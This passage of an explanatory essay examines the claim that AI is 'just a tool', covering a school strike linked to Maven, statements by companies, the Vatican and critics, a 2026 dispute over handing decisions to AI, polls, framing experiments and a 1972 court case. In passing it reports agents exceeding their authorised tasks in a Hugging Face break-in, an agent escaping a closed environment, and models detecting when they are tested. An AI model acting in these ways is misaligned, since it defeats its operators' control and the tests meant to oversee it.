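One of the strikes in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

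Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

These statements may be compatible. The software may have worked as designed on old information, and a person may have approved the result. If so, the strike would not be evidence that AI chose the school, and officers without AI could have made the same mistake from the same files. But the approval would have been a weak safeguard, because a reviewer who checks a target against the records used to select it will find that they agree, whether the review takes 86 seconds or 72 minutes. To catch the error, the reviewer needs newer information, such as a recent photograph of the building, and enough time and authority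 to act on it.

Amodei's answer also shows a gap in the maker's oversight. A company that doesn't know whether its model contributed to a strike can't identify or correct any mistakes the model made. The military may know, but until it publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether the officer who approved the strike had a real chance to prevent it.

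## What companies, officials and churches have said

Amodei answered the question about the strike in Minab as the head of a company with a product and a reputation to protect. Many other public statements about whether AI is a tool come from speakers with similar interests. These statements are poor evidence of what AI is, but they show which claim a speaker chose for which audience, and often what the speaker stood to gain.

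### What IBM told its customers

According to one story, computer makers spread the obedience claim on purpose. In the version published by IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester came back from a 1956 conference on artificial intelligence with news that frightened the company's customers. A web page at NCCU, a university in Taiwan, quotes a stronger version, in which IBM's sales executives feared that nobody would buy a machine that seemed to think. They therefore ran "a hard-sell campaign picturing the computer as nothing more than a quick moron", after which Lovelace's remark became a slogan.

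The evidence for such a campaign is thin. The quoted passage probably comes from Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI published in 1979, about twenty years after the events. The trade column has at least one detail wrong. It credits the conference with forecasting that machines would do any human work within 20 years, but Herbert Simon made that forecast several years later. A dated advertisement, sales manual or memo from IBM would be much better evidence than either account.

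There is firmer evidence that a man on IBM's payroll made the claim to likely buyers. In 1964 Samuel, then a consultant to IBM's director of research, told *Fortune*'s business readers that machines would never have a will of their own. The claim suited IBM, but Samuel probably believed it, since he still held the view in 1981, long after he had left. IBM could also profit from the opposite impression. According to an obituary of Samuel by the AI researchers John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum, IBM's president correctly predicted that a demonstration of the checkers program would raise the company's share price by 15 points.

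By the late 1960s the claim was common well beyond IBM. In his 1967 article "The Manager and the Moron", the management writer Peter Drucker told executives that the computer only carries out orders and is "the dumbest tool we have ever had". He meant this as advice, because people who use a stupid tool have to think. In 1977, Creative Computing, a book for hobbyists, called it a "familiar question" whether a computer does exactly what people tell it to and no more.

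### A tool, not a creature

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". He was answering a senator's question about jobs, and said people had a great deal of control over how they used it. At the same hearing he asked for an agency to license powerful models, and proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. His remark was only about GPT-4, though it sounds like a claim about all AI when quoted without the product's name. Both the remark and the proposals could have helped OpenAI, since the remark made its current model sound tame and the proposed rules would also have burdened smaller rivals.

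Three weeks later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did make the claim about all AI, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and he called it "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". Control doesn't follow from the other three, since a person can breed, own and use a bull without being able to control it. Andreessen was writing for the public and for politicians who were considering new rules, and his firm invests in AI companies that would have had to follow them.

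In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines needn't have it. LeCun repeated the argument at a debate in Toronto in June 2023. He still wanted to build machines that pursue objectives, and expected engineers to choose objectives that kept them obedient. That depends on training producing the objectives the engineers intended. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it had more to lose than most companies from rules that treated a released model as dangerous.

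### Agents, species and creatures

Harari, who sells books about the dangers of AI, said on the American television programme *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan answered from the Oxford Internet Institute in August 2025, with funding from the Carlsberg Foundation for a book on human capabilities. She rejects both "agent" and the popular description of AI as a "collaborator", the latter because collaboration needs partners of similar status. By her definition, an agent must act with forethought and reflect on what it does. Harari's definition requires much less, so he could call a program that trades shares overnight an agent when she would call it a tool. Margaryan also warns that people may become too dependent on their tools, which is close to Harari's worry about losing power to them.

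Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has used both kinds of language. In a TED talk in April 2024, he suggested thinking of AI as "a new digital species". In August 2025 he published an essay titled *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He saw no evidence that existing AI was conscious, but he expected that companies could soon build systems that seemed to be. He wanted companies to avoid building them because he expected people to demand rights for them. The essay makes the restraint claim, and its argument would hold even if a machine could be conscious, because Suleyman was worried about how people would react. Microsoft sells an AI companion, so it gains if customers find the product personable but loses if they think switching it off is cruel.

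Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said nearly the opposite of Altman in a speech to a conference of AI specialists in Berkeley, which he published in October 2025. He said people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". As evidence, he mentioned models that appear to detect when someone is testing them. This is a reason to doubt that a model is predictable, but it doesn't make the model a creature. Clark also compared people to a child who turns on the light hoping that the shapes in the dark are only furniture, and said that some people were spending a lot of money to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

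The day after the speech, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into accepting rules that would favour it. Sacks may have been right that Anthropic would benefit from such rules, but his accusation was not about whether its models were predictable.

### Can a company keep AI a "mere tool"?

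In 2025 OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement for researchers and policymakers that sorted possible failures into misuse by people, AI that doesn't follow human intentions, and disruption to society. The company had to release more powerful models to stay in business, and it wanted to show that it could do so responsibly.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised OpenAI's document but objected to what he saw as its unstated assumption that AI would remain a "mere tool". He inferred this partly from an example in which a misaligned AI acts on behalf of its user with unintended results. He pointed out that such an AI might act against its user, or soon have no user at all.

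The inference is only partly fair. OpenAI listed the undermining of human control as a possible failure, so it wasn't assuming that AI can't go wrong. It assumed something closer to the design and oversight claims, that engineers can make AI very capable and still keep people in charge. Mowshowitz accepted that this was possible in theory. But he thought competition would make it almost impossible in practice, because people would give the AI goals, turn it into an agent and remove the human "once the human is not contributing to the loop".

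Gwern had already argued that firms have an incentive to remove people. Mowshowitz adds that humanity could lose control this way even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. For example, a bank might let an AI approve small loans, then large ones, and then decide which businesses to support. Each step would make money and no one would misuse anything, but after ten years nobody at the bank or its competitors could judge a loan. OpenAI had a category for disruption to society, but the risks it listed there were mostly inequality, social tension and authoritarian countries getting ahead.

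### The Vatican's tool

The Catholic Church has made the restraint claim more plainly than any company. On 28 January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI mainly for parents, teachers, clergy and others who pass on the faith. It says people should use AI "only as a tool to complement human intelligence rather than replace its richness". It also makes the responsibility claim, on the grounds that a person is a moral agent and a machine is not.

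In June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that a knife is under the control of whoever holds it, while AI can adapt to its task and, if people design it that way, make choices independent of them. He still called AI a tool. Francis used the word to describe the place that people ought to give AI, so he saw a machine's autonomy as a reason to insist on it.

In May 2026 his successor, Leo XIV, published his first encyclical, a form popes use for major teaching to the whole Church. *Magnifica Humanitas* is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, as Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. He thought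 that many of the necessary principles already existed but that the world lacked institutions to apply them.

Unlike most of the speakers here, the Vatican doesn't sell AI, but it isn't neutral. It teaches that human beings have a unique dignity, and a machine with recognised rights would be awkward for that teaching. Its reasons for restraint are partly religious, but someone who doesn't share them can still accept the more practical point that a company might escape blame by treating its product as a person.

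### The people behind the machine

Some critics think that both the warnings and the reassurances distract from the companies. In March 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the harm comes from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on those people and corporations, not on imaginary digital minds.

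Malik (2023) made a fuller version of the argument for *Observer* readers that November in *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AND HUMAN EXPLOITATION*, just after OpenAI had fired and rehired Altman. He wrote that tools rarely do harm by themselves, and that a few people already hold power over the majority and can use technology to strengthen it. It therefore suits the powerful, he argued, to present the danger as technical and in the future. He also questioned aligning AI with human values, since people disagree about values. He argued that software discriminates against minorities because it has learned all too well from human practice.

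Malik supported this with an estimate of AI's abilities that now looks too low, quoting an IBM scientist who didn't expect AI to become as capable as a person even in our grandchildren's lifetimes. He also dismissed the idea of machines with power over people as unwarranted speculation, which is harder to do after the break-in at Hugging Face. But his main point doesn't depend on AI being weak. People at OpenAI built the agents behind the break-in, turned off some of the safeguards and decided to let the test continue.

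Later critics have focused on what the industry gains from fear. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of destruction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Bromwich (2026), in *Do You Want a Human World?*, distrusts the name "artificial intelligence", which he says entrepreneurs adopted to win acceptance for a new commodity. If the story about IBM is true, the industry has reversed its sales pitch. In 1964 Burck found that many researchers shuddered at the name because it upset people.

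These critics may well be right about the motive. An investor who hears that a product could overthrow humanity also hears that it is powerful. But a seller can profit from a true warning, and Wiener gave much the same warning though he had nothing to sell. Calling AI a tool can draw attention away from the companies just as well, by shifting it to the user. The critics need the responsibility claim, applied to makers as well as users, but not the claim that machines have no goals. Relying on that second claim weakens their argument whenever a machine behaves as if it had goals.

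### November 2026: should people hand over decisions?

The most prominent recent argument began with rivals of Anthropic, who didn't name the company. On 22 October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will surpass people and gradually take control of companies and governments. He said that he despised this consensus, and that people shared it because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

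Evidence for this consensus is mostly anecdotal. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer that outcome, but he feared extinction more. One unnamed employee's view can't show what an industry thinks, although Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, found the attitude was not unusual there.

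Ball argued against inevitability by noting that people who believed in it five or ten years ago would have expected much more unemployment by now. This is a fair point about timing, but slow change could still lead to the same outcome. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, many principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

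Two executives who run businesses that compete with Anthropic also spoke against handing control to AI. On 22 November, after Anthropic's AI had solved a famous mathematical problem, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea". That month he also said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

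On 25 November, Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument starts from self-driving cars. Once software is shown to crash less often than people do, it seems wrong to insist on driving, and the same could be true of insisting that people stay in charge of preventing disasters. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

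Mills also collected Amodei's remarks over the years. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. That November he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and tell humans what to do. In February 2026 he said in a *New York Times* interview that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and he argued on CBS that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than a machine would.

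Amodei replied on X within hours that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which might also be efficient but which people should still refuse. He called handing over government "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he distinguished government from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. His view on the tasks was "mixed", with limits where AI builds more powerful AI or puts too many people out of work too quickly.

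Amodei had a lot to lose, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares dipped that day below their listing-day price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

### An argument about restraint

Wang, Altman, Ball and Amodei all expect, or at least plan for, systems that surpass people, and nobody in this dispute argued that AI is only arithmetic or that it could never make such decisions. They were arguing over the restraint claim, so evidence about what today's models are would do little to settle the dispute. Stronger models make the question more urgent, because people give up more by refusing to hand decisions to a machine that decides well.

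The argument became more heated partly because people mixed forecasts with recommendations. Ball's silent consensus is a forecast, and most of those who hold it may regret what they foresee. The view that Mills reported at Anthropic is partly a recommendation. Amodei was forecasting when he said that AI will order people about, but "we really want to turn it over" is a recommendation, though only for certain cases. He denied recommending that AI govern, which is compatible with most of what he had said before. The imagined economy is the hardest part to reconcile with that denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

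His distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable. Crash statistics can show which driver is better because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but no statistic can show who should decide how much to tax people. People can also take a self-driving car off the road, while an AI that governed might control whether they could remove it. But Mowshowitz's argument applies here too, because people who hand over enough separate tasks may lose the ability to govern without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes Harari's recent version of this fear, in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

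Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". According to Mills, some AI executives were privately frustrated with talk of handing decisions to AI because they feared it would feed a public backlash. That fear gives them a reason to support human control publicly, whatever they think of it.

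### Selling agents and promising control

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of commercial and political posturing. In Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he complains that they repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin reports that Suleyman took his side against the slogans, although Suleyman had issued a warning of his own about Anthropic's approach, the subject of Holmes, in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*

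The dates give the accusation some support, and they don't spare Anthropic:

| Company | What its leaders said about control | What it said or did about agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 November 2026: people must remain in control of the future | 2 December 2026: extended its Dots to customers paying $20 a month |
| Meta | 22 November 2026: no "handover" of society to AI | 21 October 2026: announced over 10 million accounts for its agent, Muse |
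| Microsoft | August 2025: AI should not be a person | May 2025: announced "the era of AI agents" |
| Anthropic | 25 November 2026: it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously | October 2026: told investors that each Claude "directly accelerates development of the next" |

Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 was a tool. Less than two years later, in January 2025, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, which people don't usually say of a tool. But he was talking about different products, and the later ones could do more.

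Dean Ball used both kinds of language in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which launched his team's blog in August that year. He wanted individuals to have broad control over the "tools they use to express their freedom". A few sentences later he wrote that in the Hugging Face incident, agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators hadn't authorised. He also wanted people to be able to trace any high-stakes action by an AI to a responsible person or organisation. These positions conflict only if "tool" means something that does nothing without approval, not if it means something that people ought to answer for.

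Most of the pairs in the table are consistent in the same way. A company can sell an agent that buys groceries and still oppose letting AI run the country. Amodei's "fully" allows Claude to do most of the work of building its successor, though he didn't say how much would be too much. The statements are weak mainly because they commit the companies to so little. No large AI company is offering to let AI govern, so a promise not to do so doesn't change any product.

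In OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, go further than a slogan and propose to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman and Brockman do say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. That pause is a better answer to Amodei than the slogan,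 although it changed how OpenAI develops its models and not what it sells.

A company that advertises an assistant with "ongoing responsibilities", as OpenAI does, encourages customers to stop watching it. If the company also says that people remain in control, customers may reasonably ask which people it means, for example when their assistant pays the wrong bill.

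## Surveys and experiments on how the word "tool" changes judgement

Whom a customer blames when an AI assistant pays the wrong bill may depend partly on what the customer thinks the assistant is. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked Americans what they think computers are. More recently, a few researchers have tested whether describing the same kind of system differently changes people's judgements.

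### Two attitudes from 1963

In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed about 3,000 American adults on their beliefs about computers, and he published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. He used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements that people tend to accept or reject together, and found two groups. One described the computer as a beneficial tool that serves human purposes, and the other described it as an awesome thinking machine that works largely by itself and makes people seem less special.

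If these had been opposite ends of one scale, Lee would have found a single group, because people who accepted one kind of statement would have rejected the other. Instead, the two attitudes were largely independent. Suppose that 60% of people see computers as beneficial tools and 40% are in awe of them. If the attitudes were opposites, nobody would hold both. If they are unrelated, the population divides like this:

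| | In awe of computers | Not in awe |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a beneficial tool | 24% | 36% |
| Doesn't | 16% | 24% |

People who say "just a tool" treat the attitudes as opposites, since "just" rules out anything more. But the 24% in the top left corner already believe that a computer is a useful tool, so telling them this gives them no reason to be less in awe of it.

Later researchers sometimes lost this distinction. Perry Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) summarises the earlier finding by saying that people saw computers as "either" beneficial tools "or" awesome thinking machines. Morrison surveyed Australians and found much concern that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. He suggested that attitudes might have changed over the decade, but this is hard to tell because the surveys differed in country as well as year.

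C. Dianne Martin blamed the press for the second attitude in a 1993 article called "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine". Early newspaper and magazine reports had called computers "giant brains" and exaggerated what they could do. Martin's explanation is plausible, but it rests on the coverage and the awe appearing at about the same time. To show that the articles caused the awe, someone would have had to compare people who read them with similar people who didn't. Martin also assumed, in using the word "myth", that the awed people were wrong, which was a safer assumption in 1993 than it is now.

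The hobbyist publication Creative Computing (1976) printed a questionnaire with the statement "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe." 80% of adults agreed that computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks, compared with 57% of young people. Creative Computing wrote that young people seemed to see computers in much broader roles. Hobbyists' questionnaires are a poor guide to the general public, but the gap between the age groups suggests that "tool" can mean a machine for dull work to one person and something much more capable to another.

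### What people compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…", which avoided suggesting answers to them, as ready-made statements can. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the website Prolific, over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that resembled ChatGPT's, they sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

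"Tool" was the largest group, but it contained only 10% of the answers (1,233), including calculators, car engines and Swiss Army knives. "Brain" was next, with 1,187, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants and robots at 8% each. The figure for "tool" depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. Search engines, computers and libraries are also things that people use, and adding those three groups would raise the share to about 31%, still a minority.

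Over the period, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer or a search engine and more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. The researchers didn't find a significant change for "tool". (They print a correlation with time of 0.91 for it and mark it as not significant, but with 12 months of data both can't be right, so there is probably a misprint.)

They also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound. A language model estimated which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

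score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher". The share of metaphors scoring above zero rose by 34% over the period. A separate measure of warmth rose by 41%, while a measure of competence fell by 8%. These figures describe people's language, and someone can compare AI to a teacher without believing that it has a mind.

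A person's metaphor for AI only weakly predicted how much they trusted it. Together, age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6%. The results for willingness to use AI were similar. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues don't list "tool" among the strongest predictors.

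The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show whether metaphors cause trust. People who already trust AI may choose more favourable metaphors, and answering the metaphor question first may have influenced what people said about trust. People aged 65 or over also made up less than 3% of the sample in nearly every month. The researchers still suggest that it "may be more accurate" to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. That may be good advice, but a survey of how people see AI can't show which description is accurate.

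### The polls of 2026

No large American poll in 2026 appears to have asked directly whether AI is a tool or something more. Several asked about narrower claims, which is more useful because two people who both call AI a "tool" may mean different things.

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that in February, 29% of 5,119 adults first thought of chatbots when AI was mentioned, and 8% thought of robots and science fiction such as *The Terminator*. A respondent who has ChatGPT in mind when answering a poll about AI isn't necessarily giving an opinion about an agent that can make purchases.

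The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) contains the closest thing to a question about the obedience claim. In it, 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". The university takes this as a sign that Americans see AI as having limited agency, and also cites the finding that only 22.3% thought AI could make the right decisions without human supervision. But that second figure measures confidence in AI's judgement, and people can doubt that AI decides well while still believing that it makes its own decisions.

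Poll answers about whether AI might turn against people depend on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, made people choose which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to do harm while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This result doesn't show that most Americans see AI as a tool that is dangerous only in the wrong hands, because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many people evidently worry about both, and a question that makes them pick one hides this, just as a single scale would have hidden Lee's two attitudes.

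The same mixture appears among people who use AI for company. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 31% of these users considered their chatbot a friend, and 39% agreed that AI understood them better than most people do. One person wrote that the chatbot was "just a tool" and, in the next sentence, "my companion but I wouldn't say 'friend.'" Another said that anyone who thought AI was more than algorithms and data was delusional.

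Americans agree much more about what AI should be allowed to do. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of the 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 had used at least one major AI system. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. More would let it help, with 34% accepting this for hiring and 26% for parole. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

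Support for keeping AI under control is roughly twice as common as the belief that AI only does what it is told, although the figures come from different surveys. That makes sense because people who were sure that AI could only obey would have less reason to want the government to control it.

People's knowledge of AI seems to lag behind their use of it. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what they would have got by guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and they averaged 49%.

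### Describing an AI as a tool or as an agent

Researchers have to assign descriptions at random to find out whether the description itself changes people's judgements. The clearest experiment is about *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning system, which the auction house Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's publicly described the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose published code the collective had apparently adapted.

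Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, had participants read a story based on this case. One group read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and the other about an AI artist with human characteristics that acted independently. Participants then divided responsibility among the AI and the people involved, and $400,000 in awards or fines among the people only. The people included an "artist", who used the learning algorithm to make the art, and a "technologist", who created the algorithm.

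The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. They are calculated from the paper's test statistics with the approximation 2*t* ÷ √*n* for two equal groups. The statistics imply that *n*, the number of participants, was about 320.

| Judgement | Effect of describing the AI as an agent | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI | Higher | 0.29 |
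| Responsibility of the artist | Lower | 0.38 |
| Responsibility of the technologist | Higher | 0.35 |
| Money assigned to the artist | Lower | 0.60 |
| Money assigned to the technologist | Higher | 0.49 |

These are small to moderate effects. With a difference of 0.38, there is about a 61% chance that a random person who read about a tool would hold the artist more responsible than a random person who read about an agent, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Both groups ranked the people involved in the same order, holding the artist most accountable, followed by the curator who chose the work, the technologist, and the crowd whose pictures had trained the system.

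In this experiment, calling the AI a tool moved responsibility from the technologist, who made it, to the artist, who used it. Agent language made the technologist more accountable and the artist less so, although people who worry about such language often expect it to excuse everyone by blaming the machine. The direction of the effect matters more here than its size, because it gives a company that makes AI a reason to prefer the word "tool".

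An earlier part of the study, which measured how humanlike participants thought the AI was without trying to change their view, also provides evidence against a simple transfer of blame. Participants who saw the AI as more human gave it more responsibility, but they also gave more to the technologist and the crowd, and no less to the artist. The Max Planck Society's press release about the research, *When artificial intelligence creates art*, wrongly reports that people who humanised the AI thought it should get the recognition "and not the people involved".

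The experiment has limits, most of which Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the case was about art. More importantly, the two stories differed in several ways. The agent story used human-like language and also described the AI as doing more by itself. If a machine does more by itself, people may be right to blame its user less. The results therefore show that the whole description affects people's judgement, but not how much of the effect comes from the word "tool".

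Experiments on self-driving cars suggest something similar. Epstein and colleagues recount a 2014 driving-simulator study in which Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice. These features also affected how far people held the car responsible for an unavoidable crash. In a 2020 study, Tripat Gill found that people thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to, because they held the car responsible.

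In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a single word. In two studies with 397 and 622 people, they described an automated decision system using different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. But the studies didn't compare "tool" with "agent" or ask people whom to punish.

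### Do metaphors change policy?

Claims that metaphors shape law go well beyond this evidence. The fullest review is the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023). Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, including "tool (just technology)", which he thinks leads policymakers to focus on reliability and engineering, because no one could owe a tool anything. He argues that metaphors influence policy at five stages: what people invent, how scholars study its effects, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers discuss them, and how legislatures and courts respond.

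Much of the research collects metaphors without measuring their effects. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) lists several classifications, including one based partly on conversations with language models. Maas gives examples of effects, but they are mostly case histories. For instance, the US military long described the internet as a "space" like land or sea, and it created a Cyber Command. The metaphor may have helped, but the United States also had networks to defend and rivals attacking them, and might have created the command anyway.

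Maas's most relevant case comes from the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, official campaigns denounced cybernetics, the field that Wiener had founded, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and the dominant view became that computers were "tools to think with", not thinking machines. According to Maas, this held back AI as a field, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the term until 1987. The government more or less imposed the tool metaphor, and research went in another direction. But the campaigns against cybernetics could have redirected research without the metaphor, so it is hard to say how much effect the word itself had.

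As experimental evidence, Maas cites a 2011 study of crime metaphors. People who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend stronger policing. Those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on social remedies, but a majority still preferred law and order. Cheng and colleagues describe the same line of research less carefully, writing that the virus metaphor led people to endorse rehabilitation "over punitive measures". In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor, so even the modest result Maas reports may not be reliable.

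Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether calling AI a tool changes people's support for a particular AI law. Researchers could easily run one by describing an incident, such as an AI system spending a customer's savings, and changing only whether the system is called a "tool" or an "agent". They could then ask whether the developer should need a licence or pay compensation. Until then, the claim that the tool metaphor weakens support for regulation is a reasonable guess based on studies of blame, trust and crime.

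In the United States, calling AI a "tool" may do little to change opinion about regulation, because so many people already want it. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% support making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Views on regulation also seem fairly stable when other attitudes to AI change. Rutgers University reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. In the later survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

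## Court decisions and contract rules: whose act is it?

Participants in the portrait experiment could divide the blame however they liked, but a judge needs a legal reason to decide whether a particular company owes a particular person money. The obedience claim once gave judges a convenient reason. If a computer does only what its programmers told it to, then whatever it does is their act, or their employer's.

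### An insurer and its computer

Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he killed a pedestrian in an accident. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to his local State Farm agent, and then told the agent about the crash. The agent sent the cheque on to the regional office without mentioning the accident or what time he had received the payment. By Monday, State Farm's claims staff knew what had happened and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. But another division entered his payment into the computer, which automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the crash. State Farm posted the reinstatement notice on 10 October and took more than a month to tell him it wouldn't pay.

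In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), the company argued before the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit that it had never chosen to cover Bockhorst and that the reinstatement of his policy was the unavoidable result of a computer's processes. The judges replied that a computer operates "only in accordance with the information and directions" that its programmers supply. "If the computer does not think like a man," they added, "it is man's fault."

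State Farm and the judges both accepted the obedience claim, but State Farm took it to mean that nobody had decided anything, while the judges took it to mean that the company had. The result depended more on what State Farm's employees knew. Under Kansas law, a company waives a right if it intentionally gives it up knowing all the facts. Several employees had the facts four days before the notice went out, and the judges held that one part of the company must answer for what another part knows. State Farm would therefore probably have lost even if its computer had been a learned system whose rules nobody had written. The decision's most memorable remark, about programmers, mainly answered State Farm's argument that the mistake was unavoidable.

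### Contracts that no person reads

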